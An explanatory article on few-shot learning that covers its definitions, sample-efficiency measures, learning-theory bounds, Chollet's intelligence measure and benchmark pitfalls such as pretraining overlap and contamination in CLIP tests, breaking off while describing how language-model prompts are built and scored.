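# Few-shot learning in deep learning: what it is, how to measure it and where benchmarks mislead

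## What learning from few examples means, and why it is said to be missing

Few-shot learning is the ability to reach useful performance on a new task from a handful of examples or attempts. For example, a new employee can watch a colleague set a torque wrench once and then set it for a different bolt. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can do something that looks similar. If a user shows a strong model that "7 March 2021" becomes "2021/M3/07" in an invented notation, then asks for 12 June 1998 in the same style, it will probably answer "1998/M6/12". According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the best models often need only one example to use a new notation, or one reading of the documentation to use an unfamiliar programming interface.

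Yet some researchers hold that deep learning still lacks this ability. (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights.) Others reply that large models already have it, and researchers also disagree about how much it matters for practical work. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "example" and "learn" each have several meanings.

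### The parts of a few-shot test

Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification. The tester picks N classes that are new to the system, say five species of bird, and gives it k labelled pictures of each. These N × k pictures form the support set. The tester then scores the system on other pictures of the same species, the query set. Researchers call this an N-way k-shot test, so five species with one picture each make a 5-way 1-shot test, on which random guessing scores 20%. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, list 5-way 1-shot and 20-way 5-shot among the standard settings. A 20-way 5-shot test supplies 100 labelled pictures in all, so a headline that mentions "five examples" may mean five per class.

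The test is called one-shot learning when there is one example per class and zero-shot learning when there are none. A system's score with no examples is its zero-shot performance. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalizing from a Few Examples* that a zero-shot learner, having no examples, needs another kind of information, such as a written description of the class.

Almost every system starts a few-shot test with a prior, which is everything it brings to the task before seeing the examples, whether from its design or from earlier training. Part of this prior is what the model retains from pretraining, the training on a large amount of data that comes before the test task.

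A tester can use the support set in two ways. The first is to train the model further on it, which changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again. The second is to place the examples in the model's input and leave the weights alone. Any resulting change in behaviour is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples remain in the input. The date notation above is an example. The employee's lesson with the wrench doesn't correspond exactly to either method, because people's working memory and long-term memory are not separated in this way.

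Few-shot learning is older than language models. In the 2000s Fei-Fei Li, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona built a program that could learn to recognise a category of object from one to five pictures. It had first learned three other categories (spotted cats, faces and aeroplanes) and used them to form a prior, an expectation of what any object category would look like. Later work moved to neural networks, and Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced episodic training, in which a network practises on many small N-way k-shot tests before the final one. The term took on its present everyday use in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its developers put a few worked examples into the text prompt, changed no weights, and reported results that varied widely from task to task. By then, the data used to form the prior had grown from three categories of picture to roughly 500 billion tokens, which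 are words or pieces of words.

### Four things called a sample

Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. A sample-efficiency figure is meaningless unless the tester says what counts as one sample, and the literature contains at least four definitions.

In image classification, a sample is one picture labelled with the name of what it shows. In robotics, it is often a demonstration, a recording of somebody carrying out the whole task, which may contain thousands of frames and movements. Wang and colleagues count the same way in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward. They describe the few-shot version as finding a way of acting from a few recorded sequences of situations and actions. Researchers who train game-playing systems usually count interactions, each consisting of a single action and the game's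 response. A sample can also be a full practice attempt, such as one game played to its end or one complete solution to a mathematics problem.

The number of samples depends heavily on which of these units is counted. A common test on Atari games allows the learner 100,000 interactions. As *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* explains, that equals 400,000 frames of video, or about two hours of play. If each game lasted five minutes, those two hours would contain 24 practice attempts. One experimenter could then truthfully report that a system learned from 24 samples, and another that the same system needed 100,000.

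Two samples of the same kind can also carry different amounts of information. A practice attempt marked only "right" or "wrong" gives the learner one yes-or-no answer, however long the attempt took, while a demonstration of the same task shows a correct choice at every step. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) complains that a student works through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common method of training language models has the model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts at each one. The comparison is fair as a count of attempts but less clear as a comparison of information received, because the student has usually read the chapter and can often see which line of the working went wrong.

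### What a tester can report

Testers commonly use three measures of few-shot learning. The learning curve plots performance against the number of examples. The other two can be read from this curve. One is the number of examples the system needs to reach a set level of performance, and the other is the gain from examples, which is performance with k examples minus zero-shot performance.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. On the same task, system A scores 90% with no examples and 92% with five, while system B scores 20% and 80%. The table shows the rest of their learning curves, also with made-up figures.

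| Examples given | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 91% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 80% |
| 20 | 92% | 95% |

A is the better choice for anyone who needs a working system today and has only five examples. B gains far more from examples, 60 points against A's 2. The number of examples needed to reach a set level can rank the systems in either order, depending on the level the tester chooses. A reaches 75% with no examples, while B needs between three and five. But B reaches 94% by the twentieth example, and A does not reach it within the range tested.

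The gain is also an imperfect measure, because A had only 10 points left to win. The tester can instead report the share of the remaining errors that the examples removed. By that measure A removed a fifth of its errors (2 points of 10) and B three quarters (60 of 80), which leaves B ahead by a smaller margin. Gains can also arise by chance. If the tester scores each condition on a separate draw of 100 query items, the standard error of A's 2-point gain is about 4 points, so A may have learned nothing from the examples. B's 60-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points and is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

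None of this shows which system is the better learner. A's 90% may come from long training on this same task, or on something else that happened to transfer, and the learning curve looks the same in both cases. Judging which system learns better also requires knowing what each one started with.

### Why the prior decides how many examples suffice

In the date notation, the single example "2021/M3/07" fits two rules equally well, because the M could stand for "month" or for "March". Under the first rule, 12 June 1998 becomes "1998/M6/12", and under the second it becomes "1998/J6/12". A model or a person who answers "M6" does so because their prior made the first rule seem more likely. A second example dated in April would decide between these two rules even for a learner with no prior expectations, but that learner would still have thousands of other rules to exclude.

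Wang and colleagues describe the problem in standard machine-learning terms. A learner searches a set of possible rules, called the hypothesis space, for one that makes few errors on the examples. The goal is a rule that also makes few errors on new items. A rule that fits many examples well usually does. But when there are only five examples, a large hypothesis space contains many rules that fit them perfectly and fail on new items, and the learner cannot tell these from the right one. The remedy is prior knowledge, which can be used to generate extra examples, reduce the set of rules under consideration, or guide the search towards a promising part of it.

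Computational learning theory attaches numbers to the shrinking. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, apply the result to a neighbouring question, how many random tests a piece of software needs, but it was made for learners:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of rules the learner may choose from, |H| is the number of rules in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tester will tolerate an error rate of up to ε on new items, and accepts a probability of up to δ that the examples are so unrepresentative that the learner ends up with a rule with an error rate above ε. If m is at least as large as the right-hand side, the learner's rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

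To derive the bound, we call a rule bad if it gets more than a share ε of new items wrong. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and so with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

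With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, meaning at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, a learner that starts with 2^100 possible rules needs about 724 examples. If its prior has already narrowed these to 2^5, or 32, it needs about 65. Each time the prior halves the number of rules, it saves about seven examples. Cutting δ tenfold, to 0.005, adds only 23 examples to either total, whereas halving ε to 0.05 doubles both. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) notes the same asymmetry between confidence and accuracy, and calls ln|H| the capacity of the set of rules.

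The textbook also shows that if each parameter can take 2^b values, ln|H| grows in proportion to the number of parameters times b. For a million parameters of 16 bits each, the formula above gives about 111 million examples. Real networks often need far fewer, because training favors some settings of the weights over others. But the arithmetic explains why IEEE's overview *Few shot learning* says that a handful of examples cannot determine millions of parameters, and that every workable method must therefore get the missing constraint from somewhere else.

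The bound assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the test items, that one of the rules in H is exactly right, and that the learner returns a rule that fits all its examples. A tester should check these assumptions before relying on the bound. When no rule in the set is exactly right, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, gives a larger figure, (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ). With the same ε and δ, that comes to about 1,431 examples for 32 rules and 14,601 for 2^100 rules. If the prior is wrong and the true rule is not among the 32, the learner cannot find it however many examples it gets, though extra examples may reveal the failure.

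Sixty-five examples is still more than a handful, and the formula never falls below 30 at these settings, even for a learner with a single rule to choose from. The formula gives a number of random examples that is enough even in the least favourable case, so a particular learner may need fewer. A teacher who picks the examples can reduce the number greatly. Five well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one rule among 32, because each can eliminate half of the remaining rules. Examples that carry more information can reduce the number further. The string "2021/M3/07" alone fixes the order of the parts, the separator and the padding of the day. People rely heavily on this kind of structure. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues review earlier work which found that people can learn more new concepts than the number of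 examples they see. They caution that those results relied on strong assumptions about the skills and knowledge that people already had.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured the effect of the prior in image classifiers. They ran three well-known few-shot methods on eight image datasets, once with pretraining on other classes from the same dataset and once with no pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points. The support sets were the same size in both conditions, so the whole difference came from what the networks had learned earlier.

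### Skill set against priors and experience

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this dependence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts by objecting to the usual practice of scoring AI systems on tasks such as chess. A person who plays chess well must have acquired the skill through some general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program doesn't need that ability, because its developers can bring it to any level of skill by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, and the final score doesn't show how much they supplied.

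His definition therefore concerns the rate of conversion. The intelligence of a system, over some range of tasks, is the efficiency with which it acquires skill, given its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Schematically, each task contributes

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

and the full measure averages this over the range of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each. Skill is the score that the system's finished solution gets on new situations. Generalization difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing when one already has the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly. A task on which memorised training behaviour keeps working has a difficulty near zero and counts for next to nothing. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system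 at the start. Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives while learning, so a fast learner pays nothing for sitting through repetitions of what it has already absorbed.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.3 after 0.1 units of experience, but the first began with priors of 0.1 and the second with priors of 0.5. The first scores (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.2, and the second scores (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.4. By this measure, the first is three times as intelligent because it started with less prior knowledge.

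Nobody can compute the formula for a real system, because its terms depend on the length of the shortest program that would produce a given solution, and there is no general procedure for finding that length. Chollet concedes that measuring priors in full would be impractical. As a workable substitute, he proposes comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and seeing which gets there with the least experience. In the previous example, that means the fewest examples. Matching the priors is the hard part, because a person and a model pretrained on a large part of the public internet do not have similar priors in any obvious sense, and a puzzle that looks new to its designer may not be new to the model.

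Chollet presents his definition as useful, but not as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. This doubt matters less for testers, because a claim about few-shot learning that leaves out the prior is incomplete however intelligence is defined. Sceptics of the gap agree with Chollet on this point. It is the main argument of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which argues that the same network can look extremely wasteful when it is trained from random weights and very quick when it adapts from a strong base.

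### What "missing" can mean

Someone who says that AI systems lack few-shot learning may mean that training needs too much data, that models learn too little within a session, or that they retain too little between sessions. These claims are independent. A model might need trillions of words of pretraining, then learn a date notation from one example, and retain nothing of it in the next session.

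Patel's essay recently made the claim about training. He points partly to the amount of text used in pretraining, but one can answer that evolution and childhood gave people a pretraining of their own. His stronger point is about learning after pretraining. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but according to Patel, developers who want to add a skill to a pretrained model still employ hundreds of experts to write example solutions and marking schemes. This describes how companies train models and does not measure the least data they would need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a reason to expect that they use more than they need. Fresh text has been plentiful, so developers have had little reason to get the most out of each example. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as having four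 times as much text, yet buying more text has usually been cheaper.

That reply leaves the claim open. In the discussion under the post, Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post had criticised, restates the comparison so that the priors match. He suggests taking any known general learning method, letting it spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, and then giving it 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no existing method would then drive competently, or somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author grants that some ideas are still missing, particularly for learning a reusable model of the physical world, but expects them to look much like present methods. Nobody has run the experiment, so both positions are judgements.

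The claim about learning within a session concerns how much a model gains from examples while its weights stay fixed. Some evidence goes against it, since models do learn the notation and the programming interface from very little. But it is hard to know how new such tasks are. An invented date format resembles thousands of real ones, so success may show that the model's prior was already close to the answer. A sceptic would want to see equally fast learning on a task whose rules resemble nothing in the training data, preferably one where the learner has to find things out by acting, without being given clean examples. Tests of the claim therefore need to control how novel the task is, and a high score on familiar material is only weak evidence against it.

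Continual learning means accumulating knowledge over a sequence of tasks without losing what came earlier. In-context learning alone does not do this, because what the model learns is lost when the session ends. The employee can still set the wrench on Monday, but a model restarted with an empty input has lost what it learned about the notation. Developers can have a model write notes and feed them into its next session, which helps with anything that fits into notes. They can also retrain the weights on what happened, but this costs money and risks damaging older skills. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is sceptical about the gap but still describes continual learning as unsolved for work that is hard to simulate or grade automatically. It predicts that a solution will need a learned model of the environment, a way to compress the contents of a session into the weights,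 and much more computation for each real experience. To test retention, a tester has to end the session, clear the input and test again, and must record whether the model had its notes.

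## Testing image classifiers on a few labelled pictures

Image classification has the most settled procedure of any few-shot test. The tester controls the classes, the number of examples and what counts as a right answer, so it is easy to see what goes into a score. The test is undemanding in one respect, because the tester gives the learner clean, labelled examples and it never has to find anything out for itself.

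### From the class split to the final average

Much of this work uses two collections of pictures. Omniglot, which Brenden Lake and colleagues published in 2015, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues took from the much larger ImageNet collection, contains 100 classes of colour photographs, including birds, dogs, vehicles and household objects, with 600 pictures in each class.

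A tester who uses miniImageNet first splits its classes, usually into 64 for pretraining, 16 for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 20 for testing, with no class in more than one part. The tester then pretrains a network on the 38,400 labelled photographs in the 64 pretraining classes.

Next the tester draws an episode, which is one complete N-way k-shot test. For a 5-way 1-shot episode, they pick five of the 20 test classes at random, then put one picture of each in the support set and usually 15 others of each in the query set. The system classifies those 75 query pictures, and its score for the episode is the share it gets right. The tester then discards whatever the system learned from the support set and draws a new episode, repeating this several hundred times, and the published figure is the average score across episodes.

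A network of this kind has no names or descriptions of the test classes. Without examples it can only guess, so any accuracy above 20% on a 5-way test comes from the examples. How much the examples can help still depends on what the network learned from the 38,400 photographs.

### Three ways to use the support set

Prototypical Networks, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017, classify by distance. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. The method averages the embeddings of a class's support pictures to get the prototype of that class, and then compares each query picture with the prototypes:

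probability of class c = e^(−d_c) / (sum of e^(−d) over all classes)

Here d_c is the squared distance from the query picture to the prototype of class c.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and an episode has two classes with two pictures each. The robins land at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so their prototype is (1, 0). The finches land at (2, 2) and (6, 2), so their prototype is (4, 2). A query picture lands at (2, 1.5). Its squared distance is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 to the robin prototype and 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 to the finch prototype, so the formula gives "robin" a probability of 73%. If this happens during pretraining and the bird is a finch, the training step adjusts the weights to make "finch" more probable. During the test, the weights stay fixed, and the model learns from the support set only by averaging each class's embeddings.

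Matching Networks, the earlier method of Vinyals and colleagues, do not average the support pictures. Each support picture adds weight to its own class, and adds more the closer it is to the query picture. The original method measures closeness by the angle between embeddings, but this example uses squared distance to make the comparison easier. The finch at (2, 2) is at a squared distance of 0.25 from the query picture, so its weight is e^(−0.25) = 0.78. The robin at (2, 0) is at a squared distance of 2.25 and gets 0.11, and the other two birds get weights near zero. "Finch" therefore receives 88% of the total weight. The two methods disagree because the distant finch at (6, 2) pulls the finch prototype away from the query picture but has almost no effect on the weighted total. With one example per class there is nothing to average, and the methods differ only in how they measure closeness.

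Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, does change the weights during the test. It looks for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training on the support set go a long way. Pretraining runs two updates, one inside the other. The inner update starts from the shared weights θ and trains on the support set of one practice episode:

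θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the support-set error at θ)

The outer update then measures the error of the adapted weights θ′ on the query set and corrects the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β × (gradient, with respect to θ, of the query-set error at θ′, summed over several episodes)

The step sizes are α and β. At test time only the inner update runs.

A model with a single weight w illustrates the purpose of the outer update. One task has the error (w − 2)² and another has (w + 2)², on both support and query sets, and α is 0.1. Starting from w = 0, the inner update moves the weight to 0.4 for the first task and to −0.4 for the second, reducing the error on each from 4 to 2.56. The outer gradients, −2.56 and +2.56, cancel, so MAML leaves the starting weight at 0. That weight solves neither task, but it is an equally good starting point for learning either one.

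Researchers proposed many refinements of these methods, and some later tested whether the refinements helped. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, trained a network as an ordinary classifier on the pretraining classes, froze it, and fitted one new layer to each support set. When every method used the same deep network, this baseline was competitive with the specialised methods, and it outperformed them when pretrained on miniImageNet and tested on bird species. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, matched the best results of the time by fitting logistic regression, a standard classifier, to frozen embeddings. A higher score on these benchmarks may therefore reflect a better representation from pretraining, even if the system is no better at learning from five pictures.

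### What the error bar covers

Papers usually print the average with a 95% confidence interval. If the score varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester runs 600 episodes, the interval is

±1.96 × 10 / √600 = ±0.8 points

This narrow interval accounts only for the random choice of episodes, with the network and the pool of test pictures held fixed. Simply drawing 4,000 episodes would shrink it to ±0.3.

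Pretraining the same network again from different random weights gives a different average, and the interval doesn't include that variation. Suppose five pretraining runs average 60%, 62%, 59%, 63% and 61%, each with its own ±0.8. The 95% interval for the method, calculated from the five runs, is about ±2.0, and testing on more episodes will barely narrow it. A single run of each method is therefore not enough to show a one-point improvement. The interval also doesn't measure how accuracy would vary on other datasets. miniImageNet's 20 test classes allow 15,504 different sets of five, but all of them reuse the same 20 classes. If these happen to be easy to tell apart, every episode is easier.

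A further problem for users of such a system is that they will have one support set, not 600. With an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a single episode can easily score 45% or 75%. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted DINOv2-small, a network pretrained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, to satellite images with one example per class. Accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which examples they drew. They add that many papers on large pretrained models test on only one to three draws and report no error bars, so changing the random seed can reverse a ranking.

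### New classes, familiar pictures

Splitting the data by class is meant to ensure that the test measures learning rather than memorisation. A network that was never trained on pictures of robins cannot have memorised them, but it may have been trained on 64 other classes photographed in the same way. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, whose comparison of pretraining with no pretraining came up earlier, set out to measure how much that helps.

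Their eight datasets cover music notation, four kinds of handwritten character or historical symbol (Greek, Egyptian, Chinese and Omniglot), medical scans, and two sets of everyday photographs, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. The three architectures were Prototypical Networks, Matching Networks and Relation Networks, the last of which learn their own measure of similarity. For each target dataset, the researchers pretrained on other classes from the same dataset, on each of the other datasets in turn, or not at all. They used 4,000 test episodes per experiment and averaged five runs with different random seeds, which partly addresses the problem described above.

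Pretraining in a different visual domain raised accuracy by an average of 23.75 percentage points, compared with the earlier figure of 33.41 for pretraining in the same domain. The 9.66-point difference is the paper's estimate of how much the standard procedure overstates the performance of a system that will be used on an unfamiliar kind of picture.

Disjoint classes do not remove the advantage because much of what a network learns in pretraining is not about particular classes. Every Omniglot picture shows dark strokes on a plain background. A network that has practised on a thousand such characters has learned to ignore a shaky line and to attend to where strokes meet, and this is just as useful for an alphabet it has never seen. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues express the idea with a relation adapted from the theory of transfer between domains:

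target error ≲ source error + ½ × discrepancy + residual

The discrepancy measures how much the distributions of the pretraining and test pictures differ after the network embeds them. It depends on the pictures, not their labels, so it can be small even when the two sets have no class in common. The residual is the error that the best single predictor for both domains would still make. They present this as a guide to the factors involved, since the original theorem does not cover episodes with new classes.

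Another of their measurements supports the explanation. After pretraining, they trained the network further on the support set alone. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.69 points when the pretraining data came from another domain, but by only 1.37 points when it came from the same one. In the same-domain case with a single example per class, accuracy fell slightly. The support pictures evidently contained information about the domain that the same-domain networks already had. A network therefore has less to learn from the few examples in the usual benchmark than it would in a new setting.

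The average hides large differences between datasets. On the music and handwriting datasets, same-domain pretraining added 37 to 46 points and clearly beat the alternatives. On miniImageNet it added 9.97 points, only 2.02 more than pretraining on other domains, and on CIFAR-FS that difference was 2.98 points. These results do not justify subtracting ten points from every published miniImageNet score. The size of the gap also depends on the averaging method. With every pair of datasets and every test setting weighted equally, the gain from pretraining on other domains is 20.35 points instead of 23.75.

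Results also vary with which other domain is used for pretraining. With five examples of each of 20 Omniglot characters, networks pretrained on Omniglot scored 61.7%. Those pretrained on other datasets averaged 53.8%, but their scores ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so the best outside dataset gave better results than Omniglot itself. The datasets range from about 4,000 pictures to over 320,000, and this difference in size may explain part of the apparent effect of domain. The researchers also rescaled all pictures to 40 × 40 pixels to make the datasets comparable, so their absolute scores can't be compared with published benchmark results.

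For someone building a classifier with little data, the choice of source for the pretraining data matters more than whether that data is labelled. In one variant, the researchers pretrained on unlabelled pictures by treating each picture as its own class, with altered copies (cropped, slightly rotated, blurred) as the support set and the original as the query. This pretraining, followed by further training on the support set, gained 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 for labelled pretraining. The best source beat the worst by an average of 11.2 points across their methods. Choosing a source of the same broad kind as the task, such as other handwriting for a handwriting task, typically came within 2.41 points of the best choice.

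### Few-shot tests of CLIP

Galan-Cuenca's team could choose the pretraining data for their networks, but a tester who starts from a large pretrained model usually cannot. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures that it has not published. During pretraining, one network embeds the pictures and another embeds the captions, and the weights are adjusted so that each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the others. CLIP can then classify pictures better than guessing would, without any labelled examples. The user writes "a photo of a robin", "a photo of a finch" and so on, embeds these phrases, and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

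Several methods improve on this with a few labelled pictures. CoOp, one of the best known, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers that it fits to the support set. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) object that the standard test datasets of dogs, cars, flowers and aircraft are so common online that CLIP's training data almost certainly included their classes. The same problem in language models is called contamination. They could not retrain CLIP without those classes, because nobody outside OpenAI has the data, so they tried to remove what it had learned about them.

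Their unlearning step uses two sets of pictures, one of the classes to forget and one of material to keep. For every weight in CLIP it estimates how strongly the error on each set reacts to that weight, which serves as the weight's importance to the set. If a weight's importance to the forget set exceeds its importance to the keep set by more than a chosen factor, the step shrinks it, multiplying it by

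min(λ × importance to keep set / importance to forget set, 1)

where λ controls the strength. With λ = 1, a weight with importance 8 to the forget set and 0.4 to the keep set falls to a twentieth of its size. Weights that matter to both sets stay as they are.

Kravets and colleagues did this for seven datasets, one at a time, and then ran 13 published few-shot methods on the altered models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per class. CoOp's average accuracy across datasets and numbers of examples fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. The 13 methods lost about 55 percentage points on average, and some changed rank. The researchers' own method, SEPRES, fell much less, from 75.4% to 56.4%. The table shows average accuracy by number of examples.

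| Examples per class | CoOp, original CLIP | CoOp, after unlearning | SEPRES, original CLIP | SEPRES, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3% | 3.5% | 62.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 8.1% | 68.5% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 71.7% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| 16 | 78.5% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 76.9% |

(The supplement to the paper prints the 3.5% as 0.035, evidently a fraction, since 0.035% would be far below guessing.)

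As the top row shows, CoOp's 71.4% was only about 9 points above what the original CLIP managed with no examples. After unlearning, its 15.3% was about 12 points above the new starting level. In points, the gain from examples did not shrink, and the whole fall came from the loss of zero-shot performance. As a share of the remaining errors, however, the examples removed about 24% before unlearning and 12% after, so CoOp did struggle by that measure. On either measure, most of the original 71.4% was prior knowledge, so calling it "few-shot accuracy" was misleading.

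### Does unlearning damage the model?

Low scores would be weak evidence about few-shot learning if the unlearning step had broken CLIP. Kravets and colleagues checked for this on five datasets that they had used neither to make CLIP forget nor to preserve its other knowledge. Average accuracy on them fell by roughly 0.6 to 3.2 points, depending on which dataset CLIP had to forget and how they weighted the five. When they unlearned more harshly, until CLIP had lost a quarter of its general knowledge, CoOp's average dropped further, to 8.0%. So general damage does lower few-shot scores, but they found little of it in the main experiment. The check is weaker for knowledge related to what CLIP had to forget, because the five datasets show food, satellite views, textures, scenes and plant leaves. A model that had become worse at recognising animals in general could still do well on them.

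In a second, more direct check, they trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet without any dogs, any birds or any vehicles, and compared them with models that had been trained on everything and then unlearned the same group. On the left-out group, the 13 published methods averaged 6.7% with the models never trained on it and 7.0% with the models that had unlearned it. For these methods, unlearning a group seems to be a fair substitute for never training on it. CoOp did badly in both cases, with 2.9% and 4.9%, so unlearning alone does not explain its collapse.

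SEPRES, by contrast, averaged 15.7% on the models that had never seen the group and 25.3% on those that had unlearned it. Zero-shot performance was higher on the models that had never seen the group (6% to 8%) than on those that had unlearned it (4% to 5%). One explanation is that unlearning mainly removes the link between a class's name and its appearance and leaves much of the visual knowledge in place. CoOp works through the name and cannot easily restore that link, while SEPRES adds a set of trainable numbers for each class that can replace it. If this explanation is right, the 76.9% that SEPRES reaches with 16 examples overstates how well it would learn a class CLIP had never seen.

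These experiments support the claim that CLIP's published few-shot scores reflect a great deal of knowledge it already had. The experiments are a less reliable measure of what CLIP could learn about a truly new class, because 15.3% and 56.4% are estimates from an imperfect substitute for one.

### Repairs to the protocol

Luo and colleagues' benchmark, FewTrans, addresses a different set of faults. It draws 600 episodes from each of ten datasets and reports 95% intervals. For most of the datasets, an episode has 2 to 15 classes, and the number of examples per class varies, up to ten, because people who collect pictures of rare things rarely end up with exactly five of each. All methods are tested on the same sequence of episodes, so a tester can compare two methods episode by episode, and an easy episode helps both.

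Their main fix concerns how to choose settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Researchers often choose these using a large labelled validation set from the target dataset, which someone with five pictures per class doesn't have. On a single 1-shot task of satellite images, accuracy ranged from around 20% to over 60% depending on the settings, and the best settings differed between tasks drawn from the same dataset. Cross-validation, which holds back part of the support set to test settings, is unreliable with a handful of examples and impossible with one.

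FewTrans avoids choosing a single combination of settings by averaging over several. It first finds reasonable settings on a separate dataset, then tries combinations of lower and higher values around them, adapting the model once for each combination and averaging the resulting classification scores. In a trial on the satellite images, nine combinations gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%, and the classifier using the averaged scores reached 70.2%. A method that works only at carefully tuned settings tends to lose more accuracy under this procedure, as it would in practice. The drawback is the computing time, which is about 13 hours on one graphics card for 600 episodes when the method trains all the weights.

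Under these rules, the differences between methods mostly disappear. With CLIP's image network as the base, ordinary fine-tuning of all weights averaged 81.0%, and the best of seven more elaborate methods averaged 82.3%. In a separate comparison over 6,000 paired episodes, LoRA, a popular method that trains far fewer weights, beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points. With so many episodes, this advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to matter to most users. The choice of pretrained model made far more difference, with averages ranging from 68.9% to 85.3%. This agrees with what Chen's and Tian's groups found on smaller networks.

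FewTrans also tests CLIP without examples, so readers can calculate how much the examples help. On CIFAR-100, a set of common objects and animals, CLIP scored 92.9% with no examples, and training its text network on the support set added 1.3 points. On plant diseases, it started at 46.0% and gained 34.3 points. Luo and colleagues found that the gain tended to be larger where the class names were rarer in ordinary language, as with "cedar apple rust leaf". They then tested the adapted models on classes from the same dataset that were not in the support set. On these classes, CoOp and the five other specialised methods all scored below unadapted CLIP, while ordinary further training brought a small improvement.

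The researchers chose the FewTrans datasets by four criteria, none of which concerns what the models had already seen. DINOv2-base scores 99.9% on the flowers dataset with at most ten labelled pictures per class. FewTrans gives that score a very narrow error bar, but nothing in its protocol can show how much of the score is due to flowers among the model's 142 million pretraining pictures.

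## Testing language models with examples in the prompt

A few-shot test of a language model has the same parts as a test of an image classifier, but the support set is text in the model's input. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model gains from the examples is in-context learning. The results are harder to interpret, partly because the tester can describe the task in words, and with that description the model often scores far above chance without any examples. The wording and order of the examples also affect the score.

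### Building and scoring a prompt

Suppose a museum wants to sort visitors' comments into praise and complaints. The tester first chooses a template, which is the fixed wording around each item, such as "Comment: … Type: …". They then draw k labelled comments from a pool, fill in the template for each, and put them in some order. A query comment with its type left blank goes at the end, and often an instruction goes at the start. In the notation of *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023), the model's answer y comes from the distribution

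P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x_test)

where x₁ to x_k are the example comments, y₁ to y_k are their labels, and x_test is the query.

One way to score the answer is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "praise" and "complaint" and take the higher. This favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token answer gets 0.5 and a three-token answer only 0.125. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, therefore compares the probability per token on most multiple-choice tasks. The other way is to let the model write freely and extract the answer from its text, which suits models that write out their reasoning first.

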